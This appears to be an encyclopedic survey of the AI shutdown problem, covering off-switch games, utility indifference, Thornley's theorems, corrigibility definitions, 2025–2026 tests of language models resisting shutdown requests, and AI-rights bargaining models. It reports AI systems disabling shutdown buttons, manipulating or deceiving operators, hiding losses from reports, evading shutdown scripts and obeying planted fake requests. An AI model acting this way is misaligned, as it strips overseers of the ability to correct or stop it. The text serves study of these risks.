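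The kind of mistake she makes also matters, because an overseer who blocks too many good actions can lose the system's deference even if she never allows a harmful one. In the original example, if she approves every good action and misses most of the bad ones, the system still gains by asking her. If she stops every bad action but also 70 percent of the good ones, waiting yields only 1.8 and the system acts without her.

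### When the system's model is wrong

These calculations use the system's own beliefs about what the human wants. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if a programming error has corrupted them. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.)

In Carey's game, only the human knows whether a parameter θ is 0 or 1, and both are equally likely. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a cautious one is always worth 1. The system has the right formula 90 percent of the time. Otherwise it has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty system is still uncertain about θ, but it calculates that the risky action is better in both cases, so nothing the human can convey about θ will change its choice. It carries on even when she tells it to shut down. In 5 percent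 of games, the system is faulty and θ is 1, so the payoff is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other games yield at most 2 each and contribute at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the human advises.

Carey then has the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order. The human recommends the cautious action and orders a shutdown if the system does something else. This yields 1 with a working system and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty system will avoid the switch if it can reach its goal another way. It thinks the risky action is good for the human, so it expects her to press the switch only by mistake.

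A wrong prior can have the same effect as a wrong formula. Suppose an action is worth +10 60 percent of the time and −10 otherwise, but the system believes it is worth +10 99 percent of the time. If the human errs 5 percent of the time, the system trusts its own judgment over hers and acts. Acting yields 2 on average, while waiting would have yielded 5.5. The theorem does not rule this out because its guarantee that waiting is better holds only according to the system's beliefs.

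Testing the system's model of the human might not reveal the fault. Carey describes a system that can't distinguish between two of the human's actions, one better than the other. Because both actions look the same to it, the system predicts her behaviour perfectly during a trial period, but then always performs the worse one itself. Carey therefore favours a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and that would work even if much of the rest of the system were faulty.

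### Repeated decisions and costly questions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the system act only once, so it loses no future opportunities by shutting down. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, extend the game to 100 rounds and give the system two possible actions, worth −1 and +1. They also assume that the human can't force a shutdown, so it happens only if the system obeys. When the system proposes the bad action, the human tells it to shut down because her only other option is to approve. The system learns from this that the action is bad, but it still has 99 rounds left, so it skips a round and proposes the other action instead of shutting down.

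Adding a third reply, "wait", can restore the system's obedience by letting the human reject a proposal without ordering a shutdown. An order to shut down then means that no available action is worthwhile, so the system has no reason to ignore it. But this assumes that the human doesn't give the order by mistake. Freedman and Gleave expect her to make more mistakes as plans get longer and harder to judge, and suggest having her approve small, simple steps instead.

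When the system acts in smaller steps, it asks more questions, and each one takes up her time. If asking a question lowers the payoff by k, the system asks only when k is less than Δ. In the first example, it would ask if k were below 4, but at 99 percent confidence only if k were below 0.1. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut down before it picks up a mug or touches a cushion. This robot would be safe but practically useless, so the best policy is to ask about some actions and not others. A robot that follows this policy still shuts down when told to, and Freedman and Gleave describe this behaviour as near-corrigible.

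Penalizing the system for asking questions also makes errors in its beliefs more dangerous. Suppose an action almost always gains 1, but the system believes the action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000. A perfect overseer would prevent an expected loss of 0.1, so the system won't ask if the penalty for a question is 0.2. If the real chance is 1 in 1,000, acting yields slightly less than zero on average, while asking would have yielded about 0.8. Without the penalty, the system would have asked despite its mistake. Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game also penalizes questions, but its result doesn't rely on uncertainty about what the human wants.

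The human must also be the system's best source of information. Suppose she errs 20 percent of the time in the first example, so waiting yields 4. Suppose also that the system could instead disable its switch, find out what she wants another way, and then decide. If finding out reduced its payoff by 1, it would get 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this as an important limitation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the need for the human to be the best source as a separate condition of the result, since even a system with well-calibrated beliefs may stop deferring once it can learn the same thing elsewhere.

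### Preferences learned from data

In the games so far, the system's uncertainty is assumed. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model where it comes from in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to another player, who then acts. Here the human sends a list of comparisons, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The system uses them to estimate how much she values each option, then decides whether to carry out a new proposal, do nothing or defer to her.

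Benavoli and colleagues find Wängberg and colleagues' representation of human error counterintuitive, because it treats someone who makes the wrong choice as a rational player trying to minimise her own payoff. Their human instead tries to choose well, but random noise distorts how she values each option. The results agree with those of the original game:

| | Human never errs | Human sometimes errs |
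|---|---|---|
| System uncertain | Deferring is always best | Depends on the sizes of the uncertainty and the noise |
| System certain | Deferring is as good as anything else | Deferring is never best |

If sending a message lowers the payoff, the bottom left cell changes. Deferring takes one more message than acting, so a system that is certain never defers, even to a human who never errs.

The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations in which the system learned from 30 noisy comparisons. It never deferred when it kept only its best estimate of the human's preferences, but it sometimes did when it also tracked its uncertainty about them. They conclude that developers should avoid models that don't represent uncertainty, such as ordinary neural networks. The simulation is weak evidence about neural networks, because the researchers gave the best-estimate system no uncertainty, and their theorem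 already implies that such a system won't defer to a noisy human. They also count every decision not to defer as disabling the switch, including doing nothing, which is hardly a way of resisting shutdown.

People can't always rank their options. In one version of the game, the human can't distinguish between options that are close in value, so when the system defers to her, she may answer that either will do. The payoff from deferring is then a pair of numbers, with a small penalty for imprecision. The theory allows the system to compare either number with the payoff from acting. If deferring is worth 3 or 5 and acting is worth 4, the system will act if it uses the lower number and defer if it uses the higher one.

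In another version, the human cares about several things that she can't convert into a single score, such as taste and health. One option beats another only if it is better in some respect and worse in none. If the human never errs, no alternative beats deferring. But acting may not be worse than deferring, because the two may be incomparable, so under the theorem the system may defer but doesn't have to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends this kind of model by adding a shutdown command to the human's message and letting the system block or trigger its own shutdown.

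### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, a rational human knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where the human and the system each see only part of the situation. The two still share a common payoff, the human is still rational, and asking a question still doesn't reduce the payoff.

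In their File Deletion Game, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code, and only it knows whether the code is the legacy kind, written for version 1.0, or the modern kind, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

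| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older version. Legacy code fails harmlessly on the newer one. Not running the code yields 0.

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, the human expects an average of −1 from running the code, so she stops it. On version 2.0, she expects 2 and allows it. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

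The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. Their average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the most they can get without communicating. With full information, they would average 2.

The assistant bypasses the human to prevent a mistake it can foresee. If the code is legacy and she has version 1.0, running it would gain 3, but she would refuse because it might be modern. Preventing that mistake is worth more than the small loss if she has version 2.0. The assistant therefore has a reason to avoid the switch even though she is perfectly rational and it has exactly the same preferences as she does.

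Garber and colleagues also show when the original result still holds. A player's observations are redundant if they add no information about the situation to what the other player observes. If the system's observations are redundant, as when it sees a blurred copy of the human's camera feed, always waiting is an optimal policy, even if the human doesn't know everything. If the human's observations are redundant, never waiting is optimal. The original game belongs to the first case, since the human knows U and the system knows only how likely each value is.

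Between these extremes, it might seem that teaching the human more, or letting the system see less, would make the system defer more. Garber and colleagues give counterexamples to both ideas. In a variant of the File Deletion Game, the code is of type A or B and there are three equally likely versions:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

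At first, the human sees only whether her version starts with 1 or 2. She refuses if it starts with 1 and agrees if it starts with 2. The assistant's best policy is always to wait, which gives an average payoff of 1. With code A, her refusal gives up a gain of 1 on version 1.0 but prevents a loss of 2 on version 1.1, so it helps on balance.

Now suppose the human can see the full version number. She agrees on version 1.1, because code B would gain 3 there and code A would lose only 2. Waiting with code A therefore no longer prevents the loss on version 1.1 and only blocks the gain on version 1.0, so the assistant runs code A without asking and waits only with code B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the human has less control.

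In the other counterexample, the assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code. She knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees how many bugs there are. The six cases are equally likely:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can distinguish few, some and many bugs acts immediately when there are many, since both kinds of programmer benefit. It waits in the other cases, where a novice agrees and an expert refuses. This achieves the best possible outcome, with an average payoff of 11/6. If the assistant can't tell "some" from "many", it acts in both cases and waits only when there are few bugs. It accepts a loss of 1 when an expert has some bugs in order to gain 2 when an expert has many, and the average payoff falls to 5/3. A designer who limited the assistant's view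 to make it more deferential would therefore make it less deferential and lower the payoff.

More information can't lower the payoff from the best pair of policies, provided that both players know how to use it, but it can increase or decrease deference. The extra information lets the players carry out the action in new combinations of cases, and the best new combination may require more deference or less.

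### Letting them talk

If the assistant in the File Deletion Game could tell the human which code it had, she would always know what to do, so the assistant could wait every time and they would get the full payoff of 2. In general, always waiting is optimal if the system can report everything it has seen, and never waiting is optimal if the human can report everything she has seen.

Partial communication can again reduce deference. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, the system may see one of three situations, two of them rare. If it can't send a message, it always waits for the human. If it can choose between two messages, it uses them to tell her which rare situation has arisen, and acts without her in the common one. It then waits only 2 percent of the time if each rare situation has a 1 percent chance. With three messages it can report every situation, and it always waits again.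 As printed, the example has a tie, because with two messages the system could do equally well by always waiting and using one message for both the common situation and a rare one. Raising the smallest positive payoff by half breaks the tie, so the result holds.

In the File Deletion Game, a human who knows the assistant's policy can infer from being asked that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues test whether some of the odd results depend on this kind of inference, which real people might not manage, by assuming that the human draws no conclusions from being asked. She makes the same choices as before in the File Deletion Game, so the assistant still runs legacy code without her. Both counterexamples about information also hold. Giving such a human more information can now lower the payoff, so a system that chose what she saw could have a reason to keep her less informed.

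Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur outside constructed examples. But the File Deletion Game requires only that a person and an assistant each know one relevant fact and can't share it. This is common when a system acts on much more data than its user could read. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) calls the partially observable game the most general variant of the off-switch game. He starts from it to design systems that should defer even when they are certain about the human's preferences.

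### Whether avoiding shutdown is bad

An assistant that runs legacy code without asking raises the human's average payoff from 1 to 7/4. If the payoffs in the table capture everything she cares about, a rule forcing the assistant to ask would make her worse off, and the partially observable game shows that deference can be the wrong goal.

But the table may leave something out. Garber and colleagues point out that the modelled payoff may be only the closest fit to how the human behaves, and that a single payoff function often can't express everything people want. Suppose that running legacy code on version 2.0 also destroys files she wanted to keep, so its true payoff is −9, but the assistant's model still has −1. The policy that seemed best now yields (3 − 9 + 5)/4 = −0.25. If the assistant always waited, a human who knew the true figure would refuse on both versions and get 0. The assistant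 can't tell whether its model is right, so it can't tell whether its policy helps or harms her.

The model is unlikely to be exactly right if the system learned it by watching people. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study the standard methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. Each method assumes a link between preferences and behaviour, such as that people always choose the best option, or that they err less when more is at stake. Skalse and Abate observe that the real link is much more complex, and derive how far behaviour can depart from each assumption before the conclusions become wrong.

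More learning doesn't necessarily correct such an error. As a system gathers evidence, it becomes less uncertain and has less incentive to defer. This would be harmless if the system had learned the human's true preferences. But Gleave, discussing the post he wrote with Freedman, gives the example of a system that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it may decide that she has a bias against admitting her plain tastes, whereas a system that was still uncertain might have believed her.

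Gleave sees assistance games and strict corrigibility as two extremes, and thinks practical systems need some of each. Assistance games aim for the highest payoff, while strict corrigibility aims to avoid doing the wrong thing even when the model is mistaken. He prefers an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain to one that always defers. This is attractive for everyday tasks, where a mistake does little harm and the user can correct it afterwards. It is much less attractive where one mistake could be irreversible, because an assistant that is wrongly confident would act without anyone checking its judgment.

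All of these versions, apart from Carey's faulty system, also assume that the system is trying to maximise the human's payoff. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that getting a system to do this is a difficult open problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that a system that cares about human preferences has reason to treat a shutdown request as a credible signal. For a system with settled goals of its own, the request is evidence that someone is about to interfere, but not evidence about whether those goals are worth pursuing.

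## Shutdown when the system has goals of its own

Suppose a system's own goal gives it a payoff of 10 if it finishes a task and 4 if its operator shuts it down halfway. There is a 50 percent chance that she will press the shutdown button, and the system can disable the button, which reduces its payoff by 1. Leaving the button alone yields 7 on average, and disabling it yields 9. The system therefore disables the button, even though survival is not part of its goal. Unlike the system in the off-switch game, it has no reason to wait for her decision, because it isn't trying to give her what she wants.

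The incentive to disable the button is weaker if the system loses less by being shut down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) distinguishes an off-switch, which suspends a system and saves its state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. If the system could resume later and still get 9, leaving the button alone would yield 9.5, so it would have no incentive to disable it. But an off-switch doesn't help if the operator wants to change the system's goal during the suspension, because pursuing the new goal would probably serve the old one badly.

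### What a corrigible system should do

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues look for a system that has no wish to resist correction, as opposed to one that wants to resist but can't. They expect a corrigible system to

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- avoid manipulating or deceiving them
- repair safety measures such as the shutdown button, or at least report that they are broken
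- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

The shutdown problem is a smaller version of this. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, should not cause or prevent a press, should build only systems that also shut down when it is pressed, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to set correctly. In the example, the system still disables the button if the reward is below 8. If the reward is above 12, the system would give up 1 unit of utility to ensure the button is pressed. A system that couldn't reach the button might deliberately cause harm to get its operator to press it. The less utility the system must give up to influence the button, the closer the reward must be to 10, and 10 is right only as long as the system's prospects don't change.

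### Paying the system to be indifferent

Utility indifference, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, recalculates the reward as prospects change. It adds a correction to the payoff from shutdown, equal to

(expected payoff without a press) − (expected payoff from shutting down after a press).

In the example, the correction is 10 − 4 = 6. Leaving the button alone then yields 10 whether or not the operator presses it, while disabling it yields 9. If the system's prospects improve to 25, the correction rises to 21. The system still shuts down after a press, because it cannot change the correction at that point.

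Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three aims for such a design: the system should have an incentive to keep the switch, no incentive to prevent its use and no incentive to cause it. Soares and colleagues show that their version of the technique fails on the first aim. Suppose the system is programming construction machines, and making them halt when someone presses the button would lower its utility by 0.1. If nobody presses the button, the system gets 9.9 with machines that halt and 10 with machines that don't. If someone presses it, the shutdown is worth 4 if the machines halt and −100 if they carry on without supervision. The correction then adds 5.9 in the first case and 110 in the second, so the system still gets 9.9 or 10. It therefore programs the machines not to halt, because the correction fully offsets the damage.

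The technique also distorts how the system gambles. Suppose the system gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected payoff is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected payoff without a press would be 10. The correction makes a shutdown worth 10 as well, so the system builds the arm and shuts itself down whenever the coin lands tails. For the same reason, it would try to stop its operators from pressing the button after good luck.

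Soares and colleagues think calculating the correction differently might fix the gambling problem. They find the problem with the machines harder to fix, because full compensation is central to the technique. A version by Armstrong avoids this second problem but still makes the system take bad gambles.

### Thornley's theorems

All of these systems maximise an expected payoff. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks whether the difficulty persists under weaker assumptions. In his setting, a system can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose it believes that the chance of a press is 50, 10 or 90 percent respectively. According to his First Theorem, it will choose prevention if it prefers to keep running and will try to cause a press if it prefers shutdown, provided that six premises hold:

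| Premise | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available |
| Backward Induction | It thinks at least one step ahead |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It may care whether the button gets pressed, but not whether it tried to influence that |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference to it |
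| Transitivity | If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z |
| Better Chances | If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y |

Under the first five premises, each of the three actions is a gamble between the same two prospects, continuing to run and shutting down. Better Chances then implies that the system chooses the action with the highest probability of the prospect it prefers.

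This result would not apply to a system with no preference between running on and shutting down, but the Second Theorem suggests that useful systems will rarely lack such a preference. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Completeness means that for any two prospects, the system either prefers one or values them equally. Thornley imagines a system that might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. For a given length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Each short run can be exactly as good as at most one of the long runs, so the system has a preference in at least 30 of the pairs.

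In the First Theorem, the system gives up nothing to influence the button. The Third Theorem shows that a system may also make sacrifices to do so. It keeps the Second Theorem's three premises and adds that the system cares only about what it achieves at each step and about when the button is pressed. The system must also be patient, meaning that it sometimes accepts less now for more later. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that an extra day without discoveries is worth nothing to it. It then prefers discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today and shutting down, so it would give up all 50 to prevent the shutdown. A less patient system would give up less, but it would also be less useful.

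### Which premise to give up

The theorems imply that a safe system must violate at least one premise. A system that violated Backward Induction or Better Chances could hardly do useful work. Utility indifference violates Option Set Independence and has the drawbacks already described.

A more natural idea is to train the system to dislike tampering with the button, which violates the third premise. Thornley doubts that anyone could verify that the training had worked. A system that has learned not to block the button might still mislead its operator or build a decoy button, and an aversion that held in training might fail when the system could gain much more. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* replies that a system with some respect for human wishes would care whether it was defying a request. To prevent a catastrophe, it would only have to heed an emphatic warning, which is much less than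 always doing what people want. This is a fair point about how much respect is necessary, but it doesn't answer Thornley's doubt that anyone could verify that a system has it.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines how likely training is to produce a system that prefers to keep running. It considers a system in a situation unlike any in its training. If the system's learned goal favours shutdown there, swapping the values of shutdown and a state it can keep revisiting gives a goal that favours continuing to run. If training makes the original and swapped goals equally likely and there are three such states, the chance that the system favours shutdown is at most one in four. But this assumes that training teaches the system nothing about new situations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that language models carry lessons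 over, so a model that has learned not to steal one kind of animal will probably not steal another.

### Comparing only runs of the same length

Thornley proposes giving up Completeness. If a system values two prospects equally, any small bonus to one makes the system prefer that one. If it instead has a gap in its preferences between them, it may still have no preference after the bonus. For example, someone who can't choose between careers in medicine and music probably still can't if the medical job pays £100 more.

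Thornley wants systems to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Suppose a system will collect 3 coins if shutdown comes early and 10 if it comes late. By spending one coin, it can cut the chance of an early shutdown from 50 to 10 percent. A system that maximizes its average number of coins would spend it, because the average rises from 6.5 to 8.3. Thornley's system compares 2 coins with 3 if shutdown comes early, and 9 with 10 if it comes late. Spending the coin makes both outcomes worse, and the system has no preference for the longer trajectory that could make up for the loss. If it avoids actions that do worse at every length, it won't spend the coin to make early shutdown less likely.

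*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to behave this way in small grids, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. The training reward shrank when an agent kept choosing runs of the same length. The researchers measured neutrality, which is highest when every possible length is equally likely, and usefulness, which is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length of the run. The agents came close to the maximum on both. Training can therefore produce this pattern in a simple world, but the result doesn't show that a system that understands shutdown and has many ways to influence it would learn the same thing. The approach does have the advantage that run length is much easier to measure than manipulation.

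*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that neutral agents perform badly. Suppose an agent can reach one coin in two steps, or 100 coins if it delays shutdown by three steps. An ordinary agent collects 100. A neutral agent delays half the time and averages 50.5, yet it gets a perfect usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. In this example, however, the agent loses coins by not postponing shutdown, as its designers intend. The objection is stronger if length includes accidental endings, because a neutral robot would then have no reason to keep its battery charged. Designers could avoid this by measuring length only up to when the button is pressed, since a robot with a flat battery collects fewer coins before any given press.

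A more serious limitation is that the system has no reason to keep the button working. Repairing a broken button would leave the system with one coin fewer at every length, so it won't repair the button for the same reason that it won't block it. Thornley acknowledges that his problem is narrower than corrigibility as Soares and colleagues define it, which includes repair.

### Making shutdown the goal

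In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving a system the goal of being shut down. If the system escaped human control, it would press its own off-button, so the goal would act as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. To get useful work from the system, its operators would have to keep the button out of its reach and press it in return for the work.

Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, that a system that wants to be shut down would manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious. The risk depends largely on whether doing its work is the system's most reliable way to get shut down. If finishing a task gets the button pressed 90 percent of the time and threatening to cause damage gets it pressed 99 percent of the time, a system that cares only about being shut down will make the threat.

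### Where definitions of corrigibility disagree

These proposals aim at somewhat different properties. Garber and colleagues list several that Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt defined in 2023 using causal diagrams. Obedience means roughly that the system shuts down when told to. Shutdown instructability also requires the human to remain able to recognise when shutdown is needed and ask for it. Non-obstruction means that the human is no worse off with the system on than off, across the range of goals she might have.

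Suppose a trading system makes a loss and omits it from its report. The operator would have ordered a shutdown if she had known. The system later recovers the loss, and she ends up richer than if she had shut it down. The system was obedient, since it received no order, but it wasn't shutdown instructable, since the omission kept her from giving one. It may have satisfied non-obstruction, because she gained. It clearly failed the standard of Soares and colleagues, which forbids deception.

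A system with utility indifference would report a loss, but only because it benefits from being shut down after bad luck. It would hide an unexpected profit if reporting it would lead to shutdown.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values* would rule out both omissions by ranking truthfulness above success at the task. The design's five values are, in order of priority, deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and performing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain in a lower value can outweigh a loss in a higher one. Nayebi proves that such a system is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. When the system learns the values imperfectly and acts over many steps, the proof only limits the probability of a violation. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether a system modified by an attacker will ever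 violate the values. The guarantees also depend on how good the designed or learned measures of deference and truthfulness are.

### How language models respond to shutdown requests

Tests on language models in 2025 gave mixed results. Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown script. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also describes this experiment. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to comply, resistance disappeared. Much of the original behaviour may therefore have come from conflicting instructions rather than a settled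 preference for staying on.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of software work. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one coding benchmark, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks) and 1.4 percent in recorded conversations with real developers. The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they planted fake requests in files that the models read:

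| Model | Didn't comply, with check | Didn't comply, without check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

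These figures are all for Terminal-Bench 2. Without the check, a model that ignores requests may be guarding against impostors, and Gemini's record shows the danger of obeying too readily. But doubts about authority don't explain every failure. In the developer conversations, 61 percent of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature. Kimi, for instance, verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't submitted a finished fix. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant models kept working without refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

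None of the formal agents describes these models well. A system that cared only about finishing its task would resist much more often, while one with utility indifference would stop after every genuine request. Compliance also varied with the reason given for the shutdown. The models complied most often when told that someone had cancelled the task, as one would expect if they were working on the user's behalf and no longer saw anything to finish. Thornley's proposal is harder to compare with these results, because Biyani and colleagues didn't let the models choose between shorter and longer runs.

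The tests also measure obedience but not shutdown instructability. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would get a perfect score. The models were pursuing tasks given in their prompts, so their compliance is weak evidence about whether a system would comply while pursuing a goal it had acquired in training.

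## Bargaining between humans and AI systems

If designers can't make an AI system corrigible, they may still be able to give it an incentive to cooperate. Countries with incompatible aims usually trade instead of fighting, and companies that care only about profit mostly keep their contracts. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the *Virginia Law Review*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems some legal rights to create a similar incentive. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve rights.

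### Why each side would attack

Salib and Goldstein consider systems that reason strategically, have goals somewhat different from people's, and have some chance of escaping human control but would run a serious risk in an all-out fight with humans. The law treats such a system as its owner's property. An owner would rather run a system whose goals overlap with its own by 80 percent than one with 40 percent overlap, so the owner has reason to shut down or retrain the worse match. The system can foresee this and has reason to prevent it. Because governments would back the owner, the system has reason to disempower humanity as a whole, not just its owner.

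The model treats humanity and AI as single players. Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. With the human payoff first:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, since a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

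The numbers are illustrative, but their order depends on two assumptions: that attacking is better than staying peaceful when the opponent attacks, and that it is also better when the opponent is peaceful. The second is easier to doubt. If war destroyed so much that a one-sided attack was worth only 2,500 to the attacker, the game would be a stag hunt and mutual peace would be an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the game could be a stag hunt or chicken, and choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to solve. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a good test of a remedy, but their choice isn't evidence that conflict is the default.

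Treating humanity as one player may understate the risk of conflict. A company that shuts down an AI system gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation, so a company might attack even if humanity as a whole would prefer peace.

### A right not to be harmed

One obvious remedy is to forbid owners from deleting or retraining a system without good reason, while still letting them make it work for them. Humans then choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying. Salib and Goldstein assume that the right transfers 1,500 from humans to an exploited AI:

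| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Humans exploit | 1,000, 1,000 | 3,500, 1,500 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In equilibrium, humans now exploit the AI and it obeys, which is better for both than mutual attack. But if humans stopped exploiting the AI, it would do better to attack them.

Salib and Goldstein also object that the result is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AI, but if they ignore it, the AI attacks. The game still has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, like the inspection game, so the objection is weaker than it looks. If the right guarantees the AI 1,001, the AI attacks only about 0.2 percent of the time. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,500, the AI attacks about a third of the time, which is still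 much better than always attacking.

Credibility is the more serious problem. The right lowers the humans' payoff by 1,500 whenever the AI obeys, so they would gain by withdrawing it later. An AI that expects them to do so has reason to attack first.

### Contracts and repeated trade

Courts can enforce small contracts between humans and AIs, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. The AI would need property rights, so that its owner couldn't confiscate the payment, and the right to sue for harm, so that customers couldn't bargain by threatening to destroy it. A contract in which each side promised not to attack would be useless, because the winner of a war could ignore or destroy the courts.

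In the model, each side gains a payoff of 3 from each trade. After 1,667 trades, each has 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 it would get from attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides then do best by continuing to trade. They concede that mutual attack is still an equilibrium, so rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

The calculation assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker would probably keep much of its earlier earnings, so only future trades would give it a reason not to attack. In the article's three-round example, three rounds of trade yield 12, compared with 10 for an attack. But if the attacker could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would give it 18.

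Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. This is true only if the players discount the future very little. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If there is more than a 0.06 percent chance that the relationship will end before the next trade, no number of trades is enough. An economy with billions of transactions might well produce gains that large. But the argument works only if trade is worth more than conquest, and trade can benefit both sides without being worth that much.

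Even then, each side needs to trust the other. If future trade is worth V, a player should choose to trade only if the chance of the other side doing the same is above 1,000/(V − 4,000). This threshold is 99.9 percent when V is 5,001 and 17 percent when V is 10,000.

### What people could sell

Trade can continue only if people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can pay to hire someone who is worse than you at a job. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour. Betty needs an hour but charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the work herself would cost $500 in lost fees.

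An AI with too few computer chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use the chips for something more valuable. But if energy is the scarce resource, people compete with the AI for it, because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage shows that trading with people is better than leaving them alone, but not that it is better than robbing them. Alice gains $200 by hiring Betty, but she might gain more by taking Betty's savings if nobody could stop her.

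Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern people who continued to need each other, and it is uncertain whether humans and AI systems will.

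### A model in which peace can be stable

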